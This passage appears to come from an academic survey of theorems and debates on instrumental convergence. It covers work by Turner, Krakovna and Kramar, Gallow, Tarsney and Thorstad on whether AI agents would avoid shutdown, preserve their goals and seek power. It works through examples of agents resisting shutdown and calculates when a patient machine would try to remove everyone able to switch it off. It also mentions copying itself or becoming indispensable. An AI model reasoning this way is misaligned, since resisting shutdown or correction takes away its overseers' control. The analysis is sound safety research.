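Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had challenged Turner on this step before Turner changed his mind. When Turner claimed in an online discussion that most reward functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals, Ngo replied that it depends on how the agent develops. A highly intelligent planner with no goals yet probably would acquire such goals if it were trained on a random reward function. But a randomly initialised neural network trained the same way would probably get stuck in some simple behaviour early on and never form anything like a goal.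 People also choose the rewards at every stage on the way to highly intelligent agents, so Ngo thought that such agents might still lack whatever it takes to be ambitious on a large scale.

He considered it misguided to think about optimal policies at all. A human whose neurons were arranged in the best possible way for reproduction would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but that doesn't help predict what real people do.

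Turner defended the focus on optimal policies in two ways. First, engineers often use algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy, so anyone whose safety proposal fails for that policy must explain why training will stop at a safer one. Second, optimal behaviour is easier to analyse than nearly optimal behaviour, so it makes sense to begin there and then ask which differences from real agents matter.

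The first defence was weak, as Turner partly admitted in a footnote, because the convergence proofs cover algorithms that keep a separate table entry for each situation, and nobody uses those for hard problems. Against the second, Ngo argued that a simplification can change what is being studied. An optimal policy of this kind lists the right answer for every situation, which is different from skill, although the two look alike in very simple cases. He also argued that we can make useful predictions without knowing the optimum. He knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the strategy game StarCraft, but he could say confidently that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, wasn't going to take over the world.

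Turner had a better answer about which conclusions carry over to real agents. Suppose an agent could become all-powerful by carrying out some absurdly convoluted series of actions. That series would be optimal for nearly every goal, but it would be silly to predict that a real agent will find it. Most goals also favor avoiding shutdown, but we can see that for ourselves, so a superintelligent agent could see it too.

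This works for an agent that already has a goal and plans for it, but Ngo doubted that assumption. He answered that instrumental convergence concerns how an agent pursues the goals it has learned, which may look very different from reward functions. If neural networks turn out to be good at learning rules but bad at learning to plan for outcomes, agents could do well on almost any reward function without acquiring a reason to survive. Turner agreed that this was important but remained highly sceptical that his theory made anyone reason worse.

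He later added a note to the discussion saying that Ngo had been very right, that he himself had been very wrong, and that ignoring the point had made his work much less impactful. He still thought the theorems showed interesting things about utility functions that an agent represents internally and applies to the concepts it plans with, rather than about optimal policies for a training reward.

If that reading is right, the ratio of options depends on how the agent's own concepts divide up the outcomes, not on the engineers' map of the environment. An agent that lumps all its futures into "task done" and "task not done" might have no majority of options either way.

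### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to prove a theorem about the goals that agents learn. They accept that an agent may not learn to optimise its training reward. They also accept that its goals should not be treated as a random sample of all possible goals, because training shapes them to reflect what people want.

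They do assume that training gives the agent some goal, meaning internal representations of outcomes it favours and disfavours. This notion comes from *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, 2022). Ngo argues informally that many learned goals would give an agent reasons to seek power. He adds that a misaligned system might behave well throughout training because it expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Good behaviour in training is therefore consistent with more than one goal.

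Krakovna and Kramar make this precise by treating the learned goal as a reward function. They divide the states into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. The *training-compatible goals* are the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour on its training data is optimal. The training reward may be one of them, but there are usually many others.

The video game CoinRun illustrates this. The agent gets reward for reaching a coin, which in training is always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit the training data. When Langosco and colleagues (2022) moved the coin, their agent ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

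The next assumption is that training is equally likely to pick any of the training-compatible goals. Taken literally, this is impossible if rewards can be any number from zero upwards, because there is no uniform distribution over an unlimited range. But the proof only requires that goals within the same orbit (those with the same rewards in a different arrangement) be equally likely.

### The swap between shutdown and a state the agent can revisit

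The theorem is about an agent that finds itself in a new situation and can choose to shut down. Shutting down always leads to a final state, where the agent collects a reward once and then nothing more. In the 2021 model, by contrast, an agent that is off collects the reward for being off at every step forever. The theorem also assumes that no reward is negative.

The agent can also go elsewhere. Krakovna and Kramar call a state *recurrent* if the agent has some policy that is certain to bring it back there, such as a room it can stay in or one it passes through on an endless patrol. They count the visits the agent can expect to make to that state, discounting later ones. For a visit at step t after the choice, the weight is γ^(t−1), so the count is

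V = the expected sum of γ^(t−1) over all steps t at which the agent is in the state.

As γ approaches 1, V grows without limit. So for each recurrent state that the agent is sure to reach if it chooses to, V is greater than 1 when γ is close enough to 1. The theorem uses only states that meet this condition.

Suppose shutdown is optimal under some goal, which gives a reward of a to being off and b to the recurrent state. Shutdown returns γa, and heading for the recurrent state returns at least γbV. Since shutdown is optimal, a is at least bV, and since V is greater than 1, a must be greater than b. Now swap the two rewards. Shutdown returns only γb, while the recurrent state returns at least γaV, which is more. Under the new goal the agent avoids shutdown. (Goals that give zero to everything within reach are again an exception.)

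If n recurrent states meet the condition, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. The theorem about retargetable procedures then implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

The partners must also be training-compatible. Krakovna and Kramar ensure this by assuming that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training. A swap among the new states then doesn't change the rewards the agent collected in training. As a result, training has no influence on the choice the theorem is about, because the training-compatible goals agree on the training states but can give the new ones any rewards.

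The argument also seems to need a condition in the other direction, which Krakovna and Kramar don't list. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the robot spent its training in a charging bay worth 0.5 per step, beside a door to the off switch and a workshop that it could have used but never did. A goal that gives 0.9 to being off and 0 to the workshop fits this behaviour, because collecting 0.9 once is worse than staying in the bay. If the two rewards are swapped, the goal no longer fits, because the robot would have done better to go through the door and collect 0.9 per step in the workshop. The set therefore contains the goal that favours shutdown but not the swapped version. The problem doesn't arise if the robot couldn't have reached the new situation from training by its own actions, as when engineers move it to a different building.

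### Three rooms in a new building

Suppose the engineers move the robot, and someone in the new building asks it to shut down. It can comply or go to one of three rooms, where it stays for good. It gets no reward for the passages on the way.

| Room | Robot arrives at step | Discounted visits (V) at γ = 0.9 | V is above 1 when γ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 2 | 9.0 | 0.50 |
| Garden | 5 | 6.6 | about 0.72 |
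| Shed | 10 | 3.9 | about 0.82 |

At γ = 0.4 no room qualifies, so the theorem gives no guarantee. At γ = 0.6 the workshop qualifies, and at least half of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. At γ = 0.75 the garden also qualifies, and the share is at least two thirds. From about 0.82 upwards all three rooms qualify, and the share is at least three quarters.

Take γ = 0.9 and a goal that gives 10 to one of the four places and 1 to each of the others. The four possible arrangements are:

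| Place worth 10 | Return from shutdown | Best return from a room | Gain from avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 9.0 | 8.1 | −0.9 |
| Workshop | 0.9 | 81.0 | +80.1 |
| Garden | 0.9 | 59.0 | +58.1 |
| Shed | 0.9 | 34.9 | +34.0 |

Three of the four goals favour avoiding shutdown, exactly the share that the theorem guarantees. The last column shows that even the goal that assigns being off ten times the value of anything else barely favours shutdown, while the other three favour staying on by a large margin. Krakovna and Kramar don't discuss this difference.

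Their inequalities imply that the average gain from avoiding shutdown is positive in every orbit that contains a goal strictly favouring shutdown. If the agent stays on, that goal loses at most γ(a − bV) and its partner gains at least γ(aV − b). The gain exceeds the loss by at least γ(a + b)(V − 1), which is positive because V is greater than 1. The average gain need not be large on any scale that matters to people, and a penalty from outside the goal could still outweigh it.

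The agent in the theorem acts optimally for the goal it has learned, so it would give up as much to stay on as it gains by doing so. If it values the workshop at 10, it would give up as much as 80.1 of the 81 units that the workshop is worth to it. The more patient the agent is, the closer this amount comes to everything it has.

### Where the large gain comes from

The gain is so large because the robot collects the reward for being off only once. If the rewards for the four places are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9 and the passages still worth nothing, avoiding shutdown is better for 99.9 per cent of goals, far above the guaranteed 75 per cent. If the robot instead collected the reward for being off at every step, as in the 2021 model, avoiding shutdown would be better for only about 54 per cent of goals, and a robot that resisted shutdown in the first row of the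 table above would lose 81.9 units instead of 0.9.

A single reward suits an agent whose goals concern only its own experiences or activities. It suits other goals less well, because the outcome the agent values may continue after shutdown. A gardening robot that wants the plants to be alive, for example, may have good reason to think that they will stay alive after someone switches it off.

The assumption that no reward is negative matters for the same reason. If every state gave the robot a reward of −1, shutting down would incur that penalty once, while staying on would incur it at every step, so the robot would shut down immediately. In the 2021 model, being off lasts as long as being on, so subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change the robot's choice. Designers sometimes penalize an agent for each step to make it finish sooner, although a penalty in the training reward may not become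 part of the learned goal.

### Whether training draws goals at random

Turner, whom Krakovna and Kramar thank for feedback, objected in the comments on the blog version of the paper. He wrote that if the result depends on a uniform draw from the training-compatible goals, it doesn't apply to the trained networks he cares about, such as large language models. He considered this more serious than a typical limitation because he thought researchers already knew that the assumption poorly described some ordinary trained agents.

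Krakovna replied that the post assumes standard reinforcement learning and isn't meant to cover language models, though some version of the result might hold for fine-tuned ones. Turner could find no formal assumption that excluded them, but then reported that someone had privately pointed one out. Fine-tuning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and the theorem has no such penalty, so he agreed that it doesn't apply to these models.

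His main evidence came from a much smaller network that controls a mouse in a maze. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. One training-compatible goal rewards the mouse only for standing in the bottom-left square whenever the maze differs from those in training. Nearly all the others are just as arbitrary outside training, and few would send the mouse to the top right or after the cheese. Drawing uniformly from these goals therefore gives almost no probability to what the network did, which was to go towards the top right and look for cheese, especially once it was there. Turner had predicted this from the looser idea that a network develops motivations related to whatever accompanied reward in training.

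Krakovna agreed that the training-compatible set doesn't predict how a network generalises, at least when the new situation shares no states with training, but she claimed that one can still predict power-seeking without knowing which goal the agent has. She thought Turner's "motivations" were a kind of training-compatible goal, and expected an agent that acted on them in new situations to show some tendency to seek power.

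This is a fair defence of the general idea, but it doesn't rescue the number n/(n + 1), which depends on equal weights. In the example with three rooms, suppose the robot often accepted shutdown during training and this carries over to the new building, so that the goal that rates being off most highly is nine times as likely as each of the other three. The chance that the robot avoids shutdown falls from 75 per cent to 25. (Even then the average gain from avoiding shutdown is about 13.7 units, because the few goals that favour staying on favour it so strongly.)

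Another commenter defended the theorem by arguing that a network can act optimally for some reward function even if no part of it computes that function, just as momentum is conserved whether or not objects are labelled with it. The commenter concluded that the proof doesn't need to refer to internal representations. Krakovna agreed, and said she had meant the term to include implicit ones. Turner replied that one can nearly always find a reward function that fits behaviour after the fact, and that the test is whether assuming such a function predicts behaviour beforehand.

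The main dispute was over the word "probable" in the paper's title. Krakovna and Kramar take the terms "probable" and "predictive" from Rohin Shah. A claim about an AI system's goals is probable if we have good reason to think that the systems we build will have such goals, and predictive if it lets us predict how they will behave in new situations. Turner eventually granted that one can predict power-seeking from the assumptions if they hold, but he denied that they are likely to hold. He still expected agents with looser kinds of goals to show instrumental convergence, but he didn't think the post contained a valid argument for it.

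*The Veto Variable* (2026), a later paper on human override of AI systems, says the theorem replaces one idealised assumption, optimality, with another, training-compatibility. That is slightly generous, since the proof still assumes that the agent acts optimally for its learned goal in a situation it has never seen. The paper also notes that the result comes from analysis, not experiment, and leaves open whether frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable at all.

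## 2024–2025: how far random desires tilt a rational agent's choices

Turner objected to Krakovna and Kramar's theorem mainly because training doesn't draw goals at random. Two philosophers have assumed random goals for the sake of argument and asked how much we could then predict. Gallow (2024) concludes in *Instrumental Divergence* that we could predict very little. Tarsney finds more truth in the idea that most agents have a reason to seek power, but he thinks it may be little help in predicting the behavior of agents with no prospect of almost total power.

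The agents in both papers assign a utility to each possible outcome and maximise expected utility. Neither paper uses the model behind the 2021 theorem.

### A value for every possible history

Gallow wants to test Bostrom's claim, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that the "default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe". He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and supposes we know nothing about what it wants.

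A *world*, in his terms, is a complete history of everything that happens. Sia's desires give each world a number, which is higher the better the world satisfies them. He treats these numbers as random draws that meet three conditions:

1. The average is the same for every world.
2. A number is as likely to lie a given distance above the average as the same distance below it.
3. The numbers for different worlds are independent, so knowing how much Sia likes one world tells us nothing about how much it likes another.

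For some results he also assumes that every number comes from the same bell curve (a normal distribution).

A world is a complete history, so it includes what Sia itself does. Winning a prize and stealing the same prize belong to different worlds, and Sia may like one and hate the other. So no world can follow from two different acts. Gallow defends defining worlds this way with the example of an agent that most wants to calculate digits of π. If we're asking whether it will stop calculating to disempower humanity, we shouldn't rule out in advance that it would prefer to keep calculating.

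His central result is that, given any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of random numbers that are as likely to be high as low, so it is as likely to be positive as negative. This holds even if one act is seizing a power station and the other is dancing.

### From three acts to a hundred

With three or more acts, the chances of being the best can differ. An act's expected utility is an average over the worlds it might lead to, and an average over many worlds is less often extreme than the value of a single world. Gallow measures how concentrated an act's probabilities are by

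‖P‖ = √(p₁² + p₂² + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the worlds that might follow. It equals 1 for an act with a certain result and falls towards 0 as the possible results multiply. If desires come from a bell curve, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to ‖P‖.

Suppose Sia has three acts:

| Possible results | ‖P‖ | Chance that the act is best |
|---|---|---|
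| One, for certain | 1 | 38% |
| Two, equally likely | 0.71 | 33% |
| Four, equally likely | 0.5 | 29% |

If a, b and c are the squares of the three values of ‖P‖, the chance that the first act is best is

1/4 + arcsin(a/√((a + b)(a + c)))/2π.

With a = 1, b = 1/2 and c = 1/4, this is 0.25 + 0.13, or 0.38. Gallow gives the same three percentages for an illustration with three bell curves. He concludes that Sia has a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. (The act with the certain result is also the likeliest to be the worst of the three.)

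The size of this bias depends on the number of acts. Suppose one act has a certain result and each of the others has two equally likely results:

| Number of acts | Chance of the certain act | Chance of each other act | Lowest possible chance for any act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 37% | 32% | 25% |
| 10 | 17% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 4.5% | just under 1% | practically 0 |

The last column comes from Gallow's proof that each of n acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best, even without assuming a bell curve. To be the best, an act must beat the other n − 1 acts. It beats each of them half the time, and beating one makes it more likely to beat the next.

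An act's chance of being chosen also cannot exceed 50 per cent, because it must beat every rival and has only an even chance against any one of them. So the certain act can be more than four times as likely as each of 99 others and still be an unlikely choice. Gallow compares this to asking someone for a number between one and a billion. People like round numbers, so 500,000,000 is a more likely answer than 456,034, but neither is likely.

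### Later choices and present desires

A first step can have a better than even chance of being the right choice because many plans may begin with it. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia is offered a different prize each day. Taking a prize ends the game, and waiting leads to the next one. If the prizes are certain, waiting on the first day is right unless the first prize is the one Sia likes best.

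| Number of prizes | Chance of waiting on day one | Average gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.6 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.5 |

He concludes that Sia is biased towards acts that allow more choices later. The exact figures in the table follow from his assumptions, and the gain is measured in standard deviations of the bell curve. As in the earlier table on shutdown, the gain grows much more slowly than the odds.

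Sia's third bias is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose Sia can choose between prizes a and b, but could first adopt new desires that would make it choose a. Changing its desires leads to one world, and keeping them leaves two open. Each of these three worlds is equally likely to be the one Sia now likes best, so it keeps its desires two times in three. With ten prizes, it would keep them ten times in eleven.

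Gallow says only that the chance is above one half in this example, and expects the same in many other cases. There are exceptions. For example, an agent that wants above all to press a certain button has no reason to protect that desire if pressing the button changes it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

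### From a bias to a catastrophe

Like Thorstad, Gallow doesn't conclude that an agent will pursue power just because power would be useful, since getting it has drawbacks and the attempt may fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence could get power with few drawbacks. He answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. His answer is only partly right, because a more capable agent is less likely to fail, whatever it wants.

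He doesn't think any of the three biases clearly leads to Bostrom's conclusion. Inventing new technology or improving its own mind might make Sia's future less predictable, so the bias against chance could count against both. A world without people might be more predictable, but the outcome of a plan to eliminate them would depend on how they fought back. Such a world might also contain fewer choices, since other agents force decisions on us.

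A bias towards later choices can even favour risking death. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. If the game lasts at most two rounds and Sia's desires are drawn from a bell curve, it plays the first round about 64 per cent of the time. Playing makes more worlds available, and a world in which Sia dies is as likely as any other to be one it likes.

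Under the same model, the robot with the off switch blocks it two times in three, because shutdown leads to one world and blocking the switch leaves two available, the workshop and the garden. Counting long-run outcomes, as the 2021 theorem does, gives the same fraction. Gallow and Turner therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about how often real decisions resemble the robot's. Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face, so he can't say how often the biases would favour survival.

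He considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Sia might resist people who want to shut it down to change its desires. But people could also help Sia get what it wants, and other biases might be stronger.

### When similar futures have similar values

Gallow had posted a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023), to get comments. One commenter imagined a world that lasts a million steps, in which an agent can use its early steps to gain technology and resources that give it more control later. The commenter expected most agents with random goals to do so. Gallow replied that two biases oppose each other. More plans may begin with the step that opens up more choices, which would favor that step, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which would count against it. He had no idea which bias would be stronger.

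The commenter then compared two plans for such a world. One makes a million small changes, and the other improves the agent's technology first and then makes larger changes. The commenter accepted that Sia is equally likely to prefer either plan, but thought the relevant question was how often the best of all the plans begins with better technology. The commenter proposed removing both biases by making everything predictable and keeping the number of available actions the same, and still expected most agents to improve their technology.

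Whether random desires would tilt a rational agent's choices depends on the assumption that the values of different worlds are independent. Suppose a machine must permanently set a furnace to one temperature. With its present controls, it can choose 49, 50 or 51 degrees. If it first builds a better controller, it can choose 10, 50 or 90. Each route leads to three possible worlds, so if all six values are independent, the machine is equally likely to take either route.

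Now suppose the machine cares only about the temperature, and temperatures one degree apart are worth nearly the same to it. The temperatures its present controls can reach then have nearly the same value, while the better controller offers three temperatures whose values can differ widely. Building the controller is clearly better for the two thirds of desires that rank 10 or 90 degrees highest of the three, and makes almost no difference for the other third. The average gain is about 0.85 standard deviations.

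Several commenters objected to the independence assumption because they expected an agent to value similar worlds similarly. The furnace example makes this a serious objection. Resources often let an agent reach outcomes that are very different from one another, and the model leaves out this benefit if it treats 49 and 50 degrees as no more alike than 10 and 90.

One of these commenters also thought that the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one that actual training produces, and that it was far from obvious this distribution would be dangerous. Gallow had defended his own distribution as the most natural he could think of, and had asked critics who preferred another to name it.

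### Decision trees and three grades of convergence

Tarsney assumes less about an agent's desires. He represents its situation as a decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points, chance determines it at others, and each path ends in a final outcome. A strategy specifies the agent's choice at each of its decision points and produces a *lottery*, a list of the probabilities of all the final outcomes. The agent's position in the tree determines which lotteries are available to it.

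His *random agent* maximises expected utility. It draws its utilities for at least three outcomes from a distribution that meets these conditions:

- Swapping the utilities of any outcomes leaves the probability unchanged.
- The distribution doesn't rule out any range of utilities.
- The agent has no chance of being indifferent between all the outcomes.

If two options have the same expected utility, the agent picks one at random.

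Suppose this agent must choose between two positions, one of which gives it more power. Tarsney distinguishes three grades of instrumental convergence. Power is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and *absolutely* convergent if it chooses that position with probability 1. For each grade, the condition must hold for every distribution that meets the theorem's assumptions.

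### Better than even odds, but not certainty

Under Tarsney's simplest definition of power, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery that the other offers and at least one more.

Suppose a robot can reach a workshop or a garden from one position, and can reach those two places or a shed from a second position. With random desires that never value two places equally, the robot likes the shed best one time in three, and then it chooses the second position. Otherwise the two positions are equally good, and it chooses the second half the time. Its total chance of choosing the position with more power is therefore 1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3), or two thirds.

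The general proof is similar. The extra lottery can't make the agent worse off, since the agent can ignore it. The distribution gives some chance to goals for which the extra lottery is strictly better than all the others, which brings the probability above one half. The probability stays below 1 because under other goals the extra lottery is useless, so the agent is indifferent to having it.

How far the chance of choosing more power exceeds one half depends on how many places the larger position adds. If the larger position offers 100 places and the smaller offers 99 of them, the chance is 50.5 per cent. If the smaller offers only one of them, the chance is 99.5 per cent.

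A second definition requires the larger set of lotteries to surround the smaller one. From the stronger position, the agent can take any lottery available from the weaker one and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. An agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes always wants some such shift, so it always chooses the stronger position.

The other two definitions allow the outcomes to be swapped before the comparison, as in the 2021 theorem:

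| The stronger position offers | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery of the weaker one, and more | Strict |
| A set that surrounds the weaker one's | Absolute |
| After a swap, every lottery of the weaker one, and more | Weak |
| After a swap, a set that surrounds the weaker one's | Strict |

The third definition is only weakly convergent because the additional lotteries may be useless. In Tarsney's example, going up gives three outcomes chances of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the lottery from going up into one of the two from going down, so going down counts as more powerful. But an agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second, and these preferences are equally likely.

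Gallow finds results about free power uninteresting. An ability gained without giving anything up is never a disadvantage, but birthday candles gained that way are useful in the same sense. Tarsney replies that his results cover familiar examples of instrumental goals. Survival gives an agent more power because a dead agent has only one lottery, which a living agent could roughly match by doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. He thinks money and energy are less clear examples, since they would have to help with any goal at all. He concedes that most real choices involve trade-offs, so one set of lotteries will rarely contain the other.

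### Positions that no definition can rank

Tarsney proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict a random agent's choices under every distribution he allows.

In the proof, one position lets the agent rule out a single outcome, and the other lets it make a single outcome more likely. With ten outcomes, the first leaves the other nine at about 11 per cent each. The second raises one outcome to 25 per cent and leaves the other nine at about 8 per cent each.

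An agent that is easy to please might value nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. Ruling out the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while promoting a good one gives it 0.92. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. Its expected utility is 0.25 if it promotes that outcome and 0.11 if it rules out another.

A distribution can meet Tarsney's conditions and still make almost all agents easy to please, or almost all hard to please. So unless we know more about the distribution the utilities are drawn from, we can't say which position a random agent is more likely to choose. In the earlier shutdown calculations, a similar difference in how easy agents are to please changed the size of the gain, but here it changes which option is better.

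### Near-absolute power

The ranking problem disappears if one position offers *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Any agent in that position can get the outcome it likes best, so no other position can be better. Tarsney points out that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because an agent's expected utility changes only slightly when the available probabilities do.

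How much an agent gains from power depends on how well it would do without it. Suppose an agent values the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. If it can bring about any outcome with probability 0.9, its expected utility is at least 0.9. If it would otherwise expect 0.3, it gains at least 0.6. If it would otherwise expect 0.95, even absolute power adds only 0.05.

Tarsney considers an agent that can either accept a weaker position or risk a bad outcome for a chance at a stronger position. Suppose there are three outcomes. From the weaker position, the agent can give one outcome a 40 per cent chance and the others 30 per cent each. From the stronger position, it can give one outcome a 90 per cent chance and the others 5 per cent each. If it tries for the stronger position and fails, it is certain to get the worst outcome.

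| Value of the middle outcome | Weaker position | Stronger position | Highest risk worth running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.925 | 41% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 26% |

The last column is the gain divided by the difference between the stronger position and the worst outcome. All three agents would choose the stronger position if it carried no risk, but the agent that is hardest to please would accept more than twice as much risk to get it as the agent that is easiest to please.

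If the stronger position could raise an outcome's chance only to 41 per cent, leaving 29.5 per cent for each of the other two, every agent would still choose it if doing so carried no risk of failure. But the agent in the middle row would accept at most about a 1.3 per cent chance of failure to get it.

Tarsney concludes that the convergence results are more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with superhuman abilities and a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Most such agents would be tempted to seek it, unless their alternatives were already very good or seeking power had serious downsides. The results may be of little use for predicting how agents behave in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for near-absolute power, and where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet private life.

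Power in this sense doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. He expects power to become at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way.

### What the two models can measure

Tarsney and Gallow disagree partly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney lets different choices lead to the same outcome, so one position can offer every outcome that another does. This can't happen in Gallow's model, because each world includes the choice that led to it. Tarsney discusses agents that care about their own actions, and accepts that a strong enough aversion to seeking power would rule out absolute convergence. But he thinks that if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion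 to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so the weaker grades of convergence might still hold.

Gallow's second condition, which requires high and low values to balance, also excludes the agents that make positions impossible to rank. Suppose each world has a 90 per cent chance of being worth about 1 to an agent and a 10 per cent chance of being worth about 0. An act with a certain result then has a 90 per cent chance of being worth about 1, while an act that might lead to any of a thousand worlds is worth about 0.9. The agent therefore prefers the certain act about 90 per cent of the time, rather than half the time. Excluding such agents lets Gallow derive definite probabilities, which Tarsney's more general assumptions can't supply.

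Gallow's results and Tarsney's three grades all concern share, but Tarsney's second definition of power also has a consequence for gain. Under that definition, every agent that isn't indifferent gains from the stronger position and would run some risk to reach it. The result sets no minimum for that gain, as the example of the position that adds one percentage point shows.

Tarsney leaves exact probabilities to future research. He says that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. He most wants to know how likely an agent is to seek power when it would probably fail and failure would leave it worse off.

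His suggestion of independent, uniform utilities allows a simple calculation. Suppose an agent now has one of ten outcomes. It can keep that outcome or make a bid for absolute power, which succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves it with the worst of the ten. The agent already has the worst outcome with probability 1/10, in which case it makes the bid, and the best with probability 1/10, in which case it doesn't. Otherwise, the utility of its present outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between those of the worst and the best, and the agent makes the bid if that utility is less than a fraction q of the way from the lowest to the highest. The share of agents that make the bid is therefore 1/10 + 8q/10.

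When the bid has a 90 per cent chance of success, 82 per cent of agents make the bid. Half do at 50 per cent, and 18 per cent do at 10 per cent. With thousands of possible outcomes, the share is almost exactly q. It would be higher among agents that are hard to please, because most would have little to lose, and lower among those that are easy to please.

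## 2024–2026: whether wanting some power leads to wanting all of it

Tarsney's random agents could make an all-or-nothing bid for absolute power. Most power comes in smaller amounts, so an agent that seeks some power may stop long before it has all of it. Thorstad argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence don't show that such an agent would keep seeking more.

### What the argument for catastrophe needs

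His target is an argument by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of advanced AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith assigns probabilities to six premises about the years up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Building aligned systems, whose goals are acceptable to people, will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look worth deploying.
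4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

He arrived at about 5 per cent for all six together, and raised this to more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

A machine could seek some power over people without disempowering everyone. The last two premises therefore depend on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the strongest of the claims Thorstad separates. To establish it, he says, one would have to show that machines would care so little about the consequences that they would consider disempowering humanity an acceptable sacrifice.

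His own refusal to rob a bank shows that competing values can stop an agent, but it does not show that a machine will have such values or hold them strongly enough. In his 2026 paper, Thorstad raises three objections to the claim that the 2021 theorem can fill this gap, fewer than the five general challenges in his 2024 working paper.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Thorstad objects that the theorem supports the wrong premise. According to the theorem, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. This would answer someone who thinks we could just switch off a machine that was trying to take over, but it doesn't explain why the machine would try to take over.

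To get from wanting some power to wanting all of it, Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They could argue that an agent needs resources to keep its options open and to stop people from closing them. Thorstad answers that an agent may value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. Turner and colleagues could also appeal to POWER, their measure of how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals. But an agent might want to be well placed to achieve harmless goals, such as saving the whales or drinking green tea. In the working paper, Thorstad adds that an agent that prefers shutdown to any other outcome could even seek power in this sense by shutting itself down.

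Thorstad also borrows three meanings of disempowerment from the philosopher Adam Bales: machines hold illegitimate power over people, people lose the ability to build flourishing lives, or people lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. He doesn't think the theorem makes any of these likely.

He grants that the argument would work if agents saw the full disempowerment of humanity as necessary for preventing shutdown, and defenders can build on this concession. If an agent blocks a switch once, the people are still there and may try again. Suppose a machine earns 1 unit per step while it is on and nothing once it is off, and at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that people switch it off. It could try to remove that danger for good, but if it fails, they switch it off at once.

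| Discount rate | Value of living with the danger | Value of complete security | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 10 | 92% |
| 0.999 | 91 | 1,000 | 9% |

The patient machine would try for total security even if the odds were ten to one against success. In this example, wanting to avoid shutdown does give the machine a reason to remove everyone who could shut it down.

But the example assumes that shutdown is worth nothing to the machine, that the danger never fades, and that no smaller measure, such as hiding a copy of itself or making itself too useful to switch off, would deal with it. The theorem doesn't supply these assumptions. Thorstad is right that the 2021 result doesn't establish the catastrophic claim by itself. If the agent is patient and people pose a lasting threat to it, though, the result comes closer to establishing that claim than his objection suggests.

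### Counting sheep

In another objection, Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but can never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep.

Suppose the robot with the off switch can go to the workshop, the garden or a Dreamland with 98 states, and can stay for ever in any of these 100 states. If it maximises average reward and every state has a different reward, 98 per cent of the ways to assign those rewards put the highest one in Dreamland. The method that predicted resistance to shutdown therefore also predicts that most agents will go to Dreamland and stay there.

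Thorstad argues that if defenders accept the prediction, the danger has an easy fix, because designers only have to teach machines about Dreamland. Defenders could instead say that a sophisticated agent would notice how alike the dream states are and value them similarly, but they would then abandon the kind of counting that made a single "off" state look unattractive.

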